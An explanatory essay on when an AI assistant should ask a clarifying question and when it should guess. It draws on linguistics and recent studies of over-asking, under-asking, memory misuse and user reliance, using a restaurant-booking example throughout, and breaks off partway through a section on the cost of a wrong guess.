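# When an AI Assistant Should Ask a Clarifying Question and When It Should Guess

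## Why an assistant must guess some things and ask about others

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks, before or during a task, to learn what its user wants. An offer of further help at the end of a finished answer, such as "Would you like me to add a map?", does not count. People instruct assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in everyday language, which leaves out most details, so the assistant has to ask about each missing detail or guess it. Always asking tires the user, while always guessing often leads the assistant to do the wrong job. Linguists, philosophers and sociologists studied how people handle the same choice with one another decades before chatbots came into general use, and their work explains why neither policy can succeed.

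### One request and what it leaves open

Suppose a user types "book a table for dinner with my parents on Friday". This request is underspecified, meaning it leaves open at least one detail that affects what a good result would be, even though most people would call it clear. The table lists ten such details and what a good human assistant who has worked for this user for some months might do about each.

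| What the request leaves open | What the human assistant does |
|---|---|
| Which Friday | Fills in the coming one |
| What time | Fills in half past seven, after a glance at the user's calendar |
| Which town | Looks up whether the parents are visiting or the user is travelling to them |
| Which restaurant | Looks up where the user has taken family before |
| What price | Fills in the level of those earlier dinners |
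| Whose name and phone number | Looks them up |
| Whether the parents can manage stairs | Picks a ground-floor room, which suits them either way |
| How many people | Asks, because a partner or a sister may be coming |
| What the parents cannot eat | Asks, unless the user has mentioned it before |
| Whether a deposit is acceptable | Asks, but only if the restaurant wants one |

The assistant settles seven of the ten without asking the user. Facts that an assistant supplies for itself from common sense, the conversation, stored memory, files or a search are called inferred context. The assistant can usually ask about the rest in one short message about the guests and the food.

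Even that message is open to argument. A dinner for three near the user's flat and a dinner for four near the parents' house are both readings, or plausible interpretations, of the request. The assistant could pick the first and write "I've assumed it's just you and your parents". This is a stated assumption, a guess that the assistant acts on and tells the user about so that the user can correct it. The user might reply "My sister's coming too", which is easy to accommodate if the restaurant has a bigger table. If it doesn't, the assistant would have done better to ask.

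### Why no number of questions closes every gap

The table could have been far longer, since the user also wants the restaurant to be open, to eat inside it and to have a chair. *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) discusses a similar example from the philosopher John Searle. A customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes assumes the waiter will not deliver it to his house, set it in concrete or spread it over his head. On Searle's account, every utterance rests on an indefinite number of these background assumptions, and changing them changes what counts as carrying out the order. No one can put them all into words, because the added words need interpreting and bring in further assumptions.

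This means an assistant can't keep asking questions until nothing is left open. If it asks "what time?", the user may answer "sevenish", which leaves it unclear whether 6:45 would do. If it asks "any allergies?", the user may answer "Dad can't have shellfish", and the assistant could then ask whether oyster sauce counts and whether the others may order prawns. The answers are short for the same reasons the request was, and they leave gaps of their own. Searle's argument doesn't show when to stop asking, because it is about whether a specification can be complete, and a dinner can go well without a complete one.

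In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) describe when people can stop checking that they understand each other. They call the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share their common ground, and the work of adding to it grounding. Understanding is never perfect, so people settle for a mutual belief that the listener has understood to a criterion "sufficient for current purposes". If every message needed a confirmation in words, each confirmation would need one too, without end. People avoid this because a sensible next step is itself evidence of understanding. For example, an answer shows how the listener understood the question. An assistant that books the table and reports the date and time gives much the same kind of evidence, since the user can see at once which Friday it chose.

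How sure people need to be that they have understood each other depends on their purpose. Clark and Brennan report that customers calling British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. One wrong digit makes a phone number useless, so people check it. An assistant helping to plan a dinner should likewise check the date, but it can guess which bread to serve.

Even when the answer would help, a question also takes the user's time and attention and delays the work. The assistant must weigh this against the harm a wrong guess could do, such as rework, unnoticed errors or irreversible damage. Clark and Brennan list eleven burdens of communicating and argue that they vary with the medium. Typing takes more effort than speaking. Passing the turn is also harder at a keyboard than face to face, so people who type try to do more within each turn. A typed question may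 also go unanswered. *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, a study of how forum users deal with misunderstandings, found that users commonly begin to sort them out but often do not finish.

Guessing is tolerable because most gaps have a default, a value that most people would accept without remark. In Searle's example, as Recanati presents it, common sense tells people to mow when asked to cut the grass and to slice when asked to cut a cake. But Recanati also imagines a place that sells strips of grass to customers who want a lawn quickly, as real turf farms do, and mowing would be the wrong way to cut the grass there. A default can suit nearly everyone and still be wrong for people in unusual circumstances, and how badly it affects them has little to do with how rare they are. Most parents can eat shellfish, so an assistant that assumes this will usually be right, but a wrong guess may put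 someone in hospital.

### How people share the work

Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the classic account of why people can leave so much out. He argued that conversation is largely cooperative, and that each side expects the other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He divided this cooperative principle into maxims. People should be as informative as the purpose requires and no more, avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly. A listener who assumes that the speaker follows these maxims can work out much that the speaker never said. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, someone who hears "Could you close the door?" usually closes it rather than answering "yes". Grice thought the same expectations govern practical help. Someone mending a car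 who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six.

An AI assistant is both a listener and a speaker. As a listener, it has to assume that the user didn't mention the chairs because they were too obvious to mention. As a speaker, it can face what Grice called a clash, where it can't be as informative as the user needs without saying something it lacks evidence for. A minor example is reporting a booking "for the whole family" when the user never gave a number. Grice's maxims explain why speakers rely on inference, but not how much a listener should risk inferring.

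Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, measured how two people share the work of establishing what a description refers to. In each of eight pairs, two Stanford students sat on either side of a screen with identical sets of twelve abstract figures. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put her figures in a target order, and they could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times. Directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. One figure was first described as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end as "the ice skater". Matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements in the first round, 12% in the second and 3% in the sixth. The error rate over the whole task was 2%.

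The questions nearly disappeared once the pairs had built up common ground. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explained the pattern with a principle of least collaborative effort: people try to minimise the work that both of them do, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. In older theories, the speaker alone looked for the shortest phrase that would do the job, so a vague request to an assistant would be the user's mistake. On the collaborative view it may be efficient, since a rough attempt followed by a quick repair can take the pair less effort than a perfect attempt would have taken the speaker. In this account, speakers make imperfect attempts because they lack time, because the full description would be too complex to take in at once, or because they do not know what the listener will accept. Eight pairs of undergraduates sorting shapes is a narrow base for a general principle,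 although Krauss and Weinheimer had already reported in 1964 that descriptions get shorter with repetition, but only when the listener can talk back.

In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) measured how often people stop to sort out a problem in everyday conversation. They filmed 48.5 hours of informal talk among family and friends in 12 languages, including Dutch, Mandarin, Siwu in Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 moments when a listener signalled trouble and the speaker fixed it, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Listeners mainly used an open "Huh?", a question about one part ("Who?"), or a guess for the speaker to confirm ("she had a boy?"). In every language, they tended to use the most specific of these they could. The question and answer together took on average about as long as the single turn that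 had caused the trouble.

One question per 1.4 minutes is not a sound target for an assistant, because the count includes mishearing, which typed requests do not produce, and the speakers were relatives and friends with years of common ground. The division of labour does carry over. A listener could always say "Huh?" and leave the speaker to do the work, but listeners mostly narrow the problem down first, which makes frequent interruptions easy enough to tolerate.

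### Over-asking and under-asking

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students find out what happens when a listener refuses to infer what a speaker means. *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (Garfinkel, 1967) reports 25 conversations in which 23 students insisted, without explanation, that a friend or relative clarify an ordinary remark. When a woman mentioned that she had had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant, and she replied with hostility that a flat tyre is a flat tyre. When a husband said he was tired, his wife asked whether he meant physically, mentally or just bored, then whether it was his muscles or his bones, and before long he told her to drop dead.

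This is an extreme case of over-asking, which means asking questions whose answers are worth less to the user than the trouble of giving them. The students picked remarks that needed no clarification, so we can't conclude anything about how people react to useful questions. But over-asking can also make the work worse, besides annoying the user. *Asking What Matters* (2026) looked at programming tasks in which an agent, an AI assistant that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, could question a simulated user, a language model playing the person, before it started. Results often levelled off or got worse as the agent asked more questions, because irrelevant and unusable answers accumulated in the material it had to work from. The paper's own model, which prioritizes questions that are relevant and that a user can answer, matched GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions per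 task instead of 5.1.

The opposite error is under-asking, or guessing when a question would have been worthwhile, and language models are prone to it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models could often tell whether a question was ambiguous when asked directly. When the task was simply to answer, the models overwhelmingly answered even the ambiguous questions, and giving them extra documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification. The models failed to act on ambiguity they could detect, and instructing them to ask does not reliably fix this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models given such an instruction either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

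Counting questions is therefore a poor way to tell whether an assistant behaves well. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies agents that research a topic and write long reports on it. It sorts their replies to an underspecified query by whether the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed the gap. An assistant can guess about the chairs without mentioning it, but it shouldn't do the same with the shellfish. Whether an assistant was wrong to ask or wrong to guess depends on how likely the guess was to be wrong, and on how the harm would have compared with the bother of a question. Decision theory can quantify that comparison, and AI companies have published their own rules for making it.

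### Would a better model or a fuller request remove the problem?

A more capable assistant with access to the user's calendar, messages and past bookings could infer more and ask less. In the dinner example, some items would move from "asks" to "looks up", and an assistant that can read last month's message about the allergy should not ask about it. But inference requires evidence. If the father learned of his allergy yesterday and told the user in person, there is no record for the assistant to find. If the sister has not decided whether to come, even the user does not know how many people to book for. Greater capability cannot recover facts that left no evidence, but it can help the assistant notice that they are missing.

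Noticing that a request is ambiguous or incomplete is harder than it sounds. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates ambiguous requests, which have more than one interpretation, from requests that are clear but lack a fact needed to solve the problem. That paper uses "underspecified" only for missing facts, whereas Su and Cardie also apply it to ambiguity; an assistant's policy has to cover both. Ambiguity tends to be visible in the wording, but nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing, so a model can silently fill in a likely value and answer with confidence. In a long conversation, that value then affects every later turn, and the user may discover it only from the final answer, if at all. Such a guess may be harder to spot when the model is more fluent.

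The other common objection is that users who want good results should write fuller requests. Sometimes they should. A user who knows about the shellfish can mention it in a few words, so the assistant doesn't have to ask. As a general policy, however, this makes the user think through all ten rows, including the seven that the assistant could have handled alone. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* also points out that users can rarely tell what information the model lacks. A longer request may therefore still omit the detail that matters.

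Users can make a fuller request only if they already know what to ask for. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the neutral first draft and cannot say why. The assistant asks what tone the user wants, but the user is not sure. The user settles on something restrained that still reveals a little only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. A question at the start could not have revealed this preference, because the user had not formed it yet.

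Kim and colleagues built a simulated user along these lines. Its wishes range from vague to specific, and it can state them only after the assistant has uncovered them. They then instructed two small open models to help this user discover what it wanted. Llama-3.1-8B's discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0% because it mainly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user could not answer. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options instead, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. These figures are weak evidence about people because the theory is built into the simulator. A test with 75 crowdworkers provides stronger evidence. On writing tasks, they were more satisfied and finished sooner with a model that Kim and colleagues had trained to explore options while the user's wishes were vague and to refine once they were clear.

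Other work with users supports this. In a preliminary study for *DuetUI* (2025), a system that builds task interfaces together with the user, all 12 participants started with a basic motivation and revised their goals after seeing a first result. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) argues that designers usually assume users have an outcome in mind and only need help expressing it, but should consider what kind of intent users can provide at that moment. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that the AI produce a rough draft so that users can recognise what they want before the AI spends effort on the full task.

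For the dinner, showing the user the names and menus of two restaurants may therefore get a better answer than asking "what cuisine would you like?". The assistant can ask about shellfish without drafting anything first, because the user either knows the answer or can ring home to find out.

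## Finding what a request leaves open and filling it from context

Before an assistant can decide whether to ask, it has to find what the request leaves open. It can list the plausible readings and work out what it would produce under each. If two readings lead to the same result, the assistant doesn't need to choose between them. In the dinner example, the choice of Friday changes the booking, but the question about stairs no longer matters once the assistant picks a ground-floor room.

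### Four kinds of gap

Some requests are ambiguous in their wording. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks who wins at the end of "Friday Night Lights", which is a film, a book and a television series. Other requests are clearly worded but omit a parameter, a value the task requires, such as the dates of a return flight. A request can also leave out a preference. Someone who asks for a comparison of two phones may care about the price or the camera, and an assistant can write a fluent comparison without noticing that it has chosen for them.

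A request can also rest on a false premise. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who used to cycle to work but has since broken a leg. If the user asks for a bicycle maintenance plan that assumes a daily ride, the request is unambiguous, but carrying it out would be a mistake. The assistant has to notice that the request conflicts with something it already knows.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* gives some idea of what people leave out of their requests. Three junior researchers used a research agent for two weeks, and in 176 cases their final query contained information that the first one had lacked. The first query had no limit of time, place, population or field in 45% of these cases, lacked the right technical term in 37%, and omitted a preference about the answer in 33%. The sample is small, and the count covers only gaps that the researchers noticed after reading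 an answer.

In the same paper, three research agents wrote reports that met the original need less well when the benchmark questions lacked such details. The two agents that cited sources still supported their claims about as well as before. A report can be accurate and well sourced but answer a question the user didn't ask, so checking its facts won't reveal the problem.

Models also overlook some kinds of ambiguity when they list readings. Su and Cardie compared the kinds that ten models identified with those that people identified. The models identified shared names too often, as in "Who is Ben Stone?", and scope too seldom, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battlefield. A short checklist of time, place, version and level of detail may help a model find ambiguities it would otherwise miss.

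### Detecting ambiguity by sampling

A list of readings doesn't show how likely each one is. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it rarely does, and an assistant that asked would be wasting the user's time. Zhang and Choi estimate how the readings spread by having the model play the user. Their method, INTENT-SIM, works like this:

1. The model reads the request and writes one clarifying question.
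2. It then answers that question ten times as the user might, with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
3. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The share of answers in each group serves as the probability *p* of that reading. The method then computes the entropy of these shares, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is zero if all the answers agree and rises as they spread out.

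The assistant ranks requests by the entropy of simulated answers to a clarifying question, and asks about those at the top. In one of the paper's examples, the request is to translate "There, on the trunk", and the clarifying question is what type of trunk the user means. Of the simulated answers, 60% describe the back of a car and 40% a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. In another example, the user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and 80% of the answers refer to awards she won and 20% to nominations. The entropy is lower, at 0.72 bits, so an assistant that could ask only one of these questions would ask about the trunk.

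If several answers sampled for the request itself disagree, the model may not know what the user means, or it may not know the facts. If it never learned how many Grammys Houston won, it may produce ten different numbers, and no question to the user will help. Simulated answers to a clarifying question, by contrast, should vary mainly when the user's meaning is in doubt.

Zhang and Choi tested the method with GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2 on three tasks: answering factual questions, translating English sentences into French, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Whenever a system chose to ask, it received a suitable question and the right answer to it, which GPT-3.5 had written from the known interpretations, so the test measured only the choice of when to ask. Of the three rival methods, one used the model's confidence in its answer, one asked the model whether it needed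 a follow-up question, and one measured the spread of sampled answers to the original request.

INTENT-SIM was the best method for ranking requests by whether a clarifying question would improve the answer in four of the six combinations of task and model, but the signal was weak. Its scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, where the score is the probability of ranking a request that a question would improve above one that it wouldn't, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Its best result came with GPT-3 on factual questions, where asking about the top 30% of requests captured 49% of the improvement from asking about all of them. Sampling answers to the original request did equally well there. On translation, INTENT-SIM's top 30% captured only 24% of the improvement, less than the 30% expected from choosing at random.

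These models are several generations old, and newer ones may simulate users better. The method still can't count a reading that the model doesn't generate, and none of the simulated answers printed for the trunk example mentions a tree. Whether a question is worth asking also depends on the value of information, meaning how much the answer would improve the result. Even when the simulated answers vary widely, asking may add little, since one sentence can give both Houston's wins and her nominations.

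### Models that notice ambiguity and don't ask

It takes less work to ask the model outright whether a request is ambiguous. Su and Cardie tried this with 1,000 factual questions, of which human annotators had marked 425 as clear and 575 as ambiguous. Each ambiguous question came with about four rewritten versions, 2,460 in total, that each had only one meaning. Su and Cardie gave the questions to six OpenAI models, two Claude models and two small Qwen models. In one test the models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous.

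When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models recognised 55% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, while GPT-4 recognised 15%. When asked to answer those same ambiguous questions, the models asked for clarification on 0.2% to 4.9% of them. GPT-4o had the widest gap, recognising 80.3% and asking about 0.5%.

Most of the failure comes after the models detect ambiguity, when they have to act on it, because models that couldn't detect it would have failed both tests. Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, since human raters reward answers that look helpful, but they didn't test this. Their count may also slightly overstate the failure, because it treats an answer that covers two readings as a plain answer, even though such an answer may serve the user better than a question would.

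*Knowing but Not Showing* also gives only weak evidence that models know when a question is ambiguous. GPT-4o called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, along with 65% of the rewrites meant to remove ambiguity. An assistant that asked whenever GPT-4o called a question ambiguous would ask about most clear questions too. Averaging each model's accuracy on clear questions with its accuracy on ambiguous ones gives between 51% and 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Models rarely asked clarifying questions unprompted, and they did no better at choosing when to ask. The smaller Claude model asked about 5.4% of the clear questions and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones.

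More recent agents behave in much the same way. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested seven of them, including Claude Opus 5, on incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone. By default, the agents rarely asked questions. The researchers then added a step requiring the agent to look for gaps and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5 then asked about 85% of the details that only the user could supply, up from 26%, and completed 54% of tasks correctly, up from 39%. But the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%. The separate step gets the model to ask more, but the model is still poor at telling which gaps need the user.

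### Filling gaps without troubling the user

Ning and colleagues sorted the missing details by where the answer could come from. When a user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations show which restaurant the user means, but not how many people are coming tomorrow or at what time. The assistant should look up the restaurant and ask for the party size and time.

The best place to look for missing details is the current conversation, because what the user said there is usually recent and said with this task in mind. Files and searches can settle facts, such as whether a restaurant opens on Fridays, but they seldom reveal what the user wants. In Su and Cardie's study, adding relevant Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions, but only from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The passages also made models less likely to ask for clarification.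 The larger Claude model asked about 2.3% of the ambiguous questions without the passages and 0.3% with them, perhaps because a passage that answers one reading of a question can make the question look settled.

Stored memory of what the user said or did in earlier sessions can make many questions unnecessary. Ning and colleagues gave their agents up to 3,051 events from an invented user's phone. With no history, the small model Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right. With the 50 most relevant events it got 63%, and the full history did not improve on that.

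More history did not help with details that the history couldn't contain. As the history grew, the share of those details that the same model asked about fell from 34% to 21%. Sometimes the agent noticed the gap and guessed anyway, often by reading too much into past behaviour. At other times it never noticed there was a choice. One agent that was asked to book a round trip without being given dates accepted the dates the app had filled in. Real records are also messier than the history in this test, which the researchers had edited to support clear preferences.

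### How memory can mislead

Facts go out of date, and users seldom say so. Chao and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. For example, a user who once said they live in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the standard models, was right 92% of the time when asked directly whether the earlier fact still held, but when a request took that fact for granted, the model challenged it only 30% of the time. When the change was indirect, such as a broken leg that rules out cycling, the figures were 69% and 14%. Su and Cardie found the same pattern with ambiguity.

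Retrieving the newer remark wasn't enough to fix this. The memory system LightMem retrieved it in 78% of the cases where a request presupposed the old fact, and the model still failed 99% of those. Chao and colleagues had more success by checking old memories whenever a new one arrived and marking those that no longer held. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 9% to 68%. The gain was smaller on ordinary requests that depended on the new fact without hinting at the old one, where the model scored 32% for direct changes and 43% for indirect ones.

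An assistant with memory can also mistake its own suggestions for the user's wishes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers to decline all future sales pitches. The user changes the subject. Weeks later a pitch arrives, and the assistant finds the arrangement in its memory and declines. The paper tested agents on matched pairs of histories. To pass a pair, an agent had to act when the user had accepted such an offer and check first when the user had ignored it. The best combination of model and memory system passed 23% of pairs. Agents with the full conversation record passed at most 14%, so the way memory systems summarise isn't the only problem. All four models in this test were lightweight, and stronger models may do better. Recording whether the user had agreed raised one model's score from 9% to 34%.

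A memory can be true, current and about the user, but irrelevant to the task. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences like this 86% of the time, while four language models did so 6% to 38% of the time. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used questions where personal details were unnecessary or harmful, and found that adding memory cut scores by 26% to 61%. The memory systems returned entries even for unrelated questions, and the models gave each word of memory more than twice as much attention as each word of the question.

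*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same fault in 18 models. The median model let a memory from one part of the user's life distort an answer about another in 53% of cases, and rates ranged from 4% to 91% across models. These aren't everyday rates, because the researchers had searched for cases that would trigger the fault and counted one bad answer in three attempts as a failure.

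Filtering out memories that don't closely resemble the request can also remove helpful ones. In the same study, a strict filter cut this leakage from 50% to zero but raised the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Instructing the models to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant gave a better balance between the two errors. Feng and colleagues have the model predict how the user would have worded the request if they had meant the preference to apply, then compare that with what the user wrote. For example, a user who wanted drumming at bedtime would probably have said so. The method fixed about 80% of known bad cases in a commercial assistant. On their own harder test, which involved several preferences at once, it judged every preference correctly only 24% of the time.

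An assistant may also guess at who the user is. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote conversations in which users asked about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with particular groups. They then used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state, to tell which group the model had placed the user in. After conversations about stereotypically Asian items, the probe on Google's Gemma 2 indicated an Asian user 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. Even when users stated their gender, Llama 3.1 still assigned some of them the wrong one in up to 39% of cases if their hobbies suggested it.

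The three models in that study were small, and the effect was much weaker in their visible answers, which also makes it hard to catch. Asking an assistant what it has assumed is a poor way to find out. When users asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

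### When inferred context is safe to use silently

These failures suggest that an assistant can use inferred context without mentioning it when four conditions hold: the context comes from something the user said or did or, on a matter of fact, from a reliable source; it applies to this task; nothing later has undermined it; and the user would notice a mistake in time to fix it easily. If only the last condition fails, the assistant should tell the user what it is relying on. If any other condition fails, the assistant has to treat the gap as still open. The user's current request always overrides habit, so someone who normally takes the cheapest ride but asks for a premium one today should get the premium one.

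None of these studies tests the whole rule, but it is easy to apply to the dinner with the user's parents.

| What the assistant finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The user said earlier in the conversation that the parents arrive this Friday | Book this Friday |
| The user took the parents to the same restaurant on their last three visits | Book it, since the confirmation will show the name |
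| The assistant once offered to book all dinners for seven, and the user didn't reply | Disregard the offer |
| An old note says the father eats anything, but last week the user asked about diets for kidney disease | Ask what he can eat |
| The user likes loud bars | Leave this out of a dinner with parents |
| The user often asks for Korean recipes | Infer nothing about the family's background |

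The assistant should also be careful when the record doesn't mention something. Families rarely write down what they all know, so a year of messages with no mention of an allergy is only weak evidence that nobody has one. The assistant can rely on that evidence when it picks a restaurant, but it shouldn't tell the kitchen that the party has no allergies.

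## Estimating the cost of a question and of a wrong guess

If the context doesn't fill a gap in a request, the assistant must either ask the user or guess and risk being wrong. Whoever sets its policy can measure most of the burden of a question or a wrong guess in minutes of the user's time, and rough estimates are enough to calculate whether a question is worth asking.

### What a question costs

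The user has to read a question, think, type an answer and wait for the work to resume, and each question uses up some of their patience. For "How many of you are coming on Friday?", reading and typing take a few seconds. Thinking takes seconds if the user knows the answer, but they have to make a phone call if their sister hasn't decided. The wait is easy to overlook. A user who sends the request and goes into an hour-long meeting expects the booking to be made when they come out. If they find a question instead, the booking has been delayed by an hour, even though the question may take only ten seconds to answer.

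A question's format also affects how much effort it takes to answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant with free-response, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and treats each format as requiring a different amount of effort from the user.

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, timed people's answers to the simplest kind of question. Paid online workers read the description of a product on Amazon, then tried to find it again by answering questions from memory with "yes", "no" or "not sure". The median answer took five seconds. The median was 8.2 seconds for "not sure" and 4.7 seconds for a correct answer.

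The workers could stop whenever they liked. In one group, the system always used the right answer, whatever the worker had clicked. They answered an average of 11 questions per product, with a median of 7 and a range from 2 to 48. Most said they stopped because they had found the product, and 14% because they were tired of answering. In a second group, the system used the workers' real answers, 12% of which were wrong. They answered 21 questions on average. Of this group, 34% stopped because they were tired and 22% because the questions were irrelevant.

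Eleven questions would be far too many for most requests to a chat assistant. The workers were paid, each answer took one click, and sixteen product pictures changed after every click, so they could see their progress. The more useful finding is that more people gave up in the group whose answers weren't getting them anywhere. A user can also put time and effort into answering a question and still give the assistant a wrong detail.

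### Good and poor questions in web search

Before chat assistants became common, most of what researchers knew about users' patience came from studies of search engines. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave 89 people search tasks, such as gathering information about Bellevue, a city in Washington State. Some used a plain search page, and others saw a question above the results. The researchers wrote the questions and graded their quality with help from pilot users. For the Bellevue task, a good question asked which Bellevue the person meant and listed five, while a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

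Users clicked an answer about 63% of the time when the question was good and 26% of the time when it was poor. The table shows their average satisfaction, out of five, and how quickly they found relevant pages.

| What users saw | Satisfaction | Relevant pages found per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 3.33 | 1.7 |
| Good questions only | 3.65 | 2.0 |
| Poor questions only | 3.00 | 1.9 |
| A question with every search | 3.17 to 3.32 | 1.2 to 1.4 |

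Asking a question at every search slowed people down, even when some of the questions were good. Those sessions lasted more than 100 seconds on average, compared with 67 seconds for sessions without questions. A poor question also lowered satisfaction even when a good one followed it, with an average of 3.04 in those sessions, compared with 3.33 when both questions were good. The differences in satisfaction are small compared with the spread among users, and there were only four tasks, so the ranking of the conditions is better evidence than the sizes of the gaps.

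*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger study in which good questions also improved search performance and satisfaction. Mediocre questions did harm in this study, whereas in the 89-person study people who saw only mediocre questions were almost as satisfied as those who saw only good ones. In both studies, poor questions were worse than none.

People tolerate more questions when the subject matters to them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had used Google prototypes to discuss their own health concerns. One prototype asked at least four questions before it answered, and participants valued the questions despite waiting several turns for an answer. In a later blind comparison, 130 people preferred a model tuned to ask questions to the untuned version, and even rated it more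 efficient. But the tuned version also showed its best answer so far in a column beside the questions, which removed most of the waiting. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the layout.

### Questions can raise reliance more than quality

Several of these results are based on how much people liked being asked, which may have little to do with whether the answer was right. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do with a recommendation after an assistant has asked them questions.

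The participants were 180 English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Most used AI tools daily or weekly. Each participant worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, renting an apartment or arranging a group dinner. For each decision, a written brief set three firm requirements and left three preferences open. Half the participants received the assistant's recommendation straight away, with the open preferences filled in at random. The other half first answered two multiple-choice questions about those preferences, then received a recommendation based on their answers.

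Every participant saw one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user would rather install it alone or have someone else do it. The flawed recommendation matched a preference for installing it alone, but the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the error by comparing the recommendation with the brief, which stayed on the screen. Zheng and colleagues had written every paragraph in advance, so both groups saw the same errors equally often.

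| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
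| Flawed recommendations where the participant named the error | 38% | 30% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the last. Participants rated the questions' usefulness 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10, and few considered them much effort.

The questions led to recommendations that suited people better, so requests to change a recommendation for reasons of taste fell from 19% to 11%. But acceptance of flawed recommendations rose by 13 percentage points, almost as much as the 15-point rise for sound ones, so people were barely better at telling the two apart after answering questions.

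The effect was strongest on the topics the assistant had asked about. When the error fell within one of those topics, participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of the flawed recommendations and named 23% of the errors. When it fell elsewhere, they accepted 43% and named 37%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it, much as speakers in Clark and Brennan's account stop checking when they believe the listener has understood. Seeing their own choice in the recommendation may also reassure them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every question also changed the recommendation.

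The two groups did not differ significantly on a standard set of trust questions, although 81% of those who had answered the assistant's questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final answer more. People seem to have relied more on the recommendation without changing their general opinion of the assistant. Participants had no personal stake in the choices, and people spending their own money might check more carefully. Other kinds of error may be harder to catch, since in a pilot with 21 people, six found the broken requirement and only one found a factual error.

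Satisfaction rose in this experiment while the number of broken requirements stayed the same, so it is a poor measure of how useful a question is. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) describes a similar result with voice search, where clarifying questions improved users' experience even when they didn't improve the system's performance. The web-search ratings did fall when the questions were poor, so satisfaction can still help identify irritating questions. Measuring whether questions improve the work requires comparing the result with what the user needed.

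Zheng's results also suggest that a wrong guess can be more harmful after a question about a different detail, because the question can make users less likely to catch the error. An assistant that has asked what the father can't eat should check for itself that the restaurant serves food at the time it has booked, since the user may assume that dinner is taken care of.

### What a wrong guess costs

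When an assistant guesses wrong, the user has to notice the error, explain it, wait for the assistant to redo the work, and check it again. Some errors go unnoticed, and some do irreversible harm.

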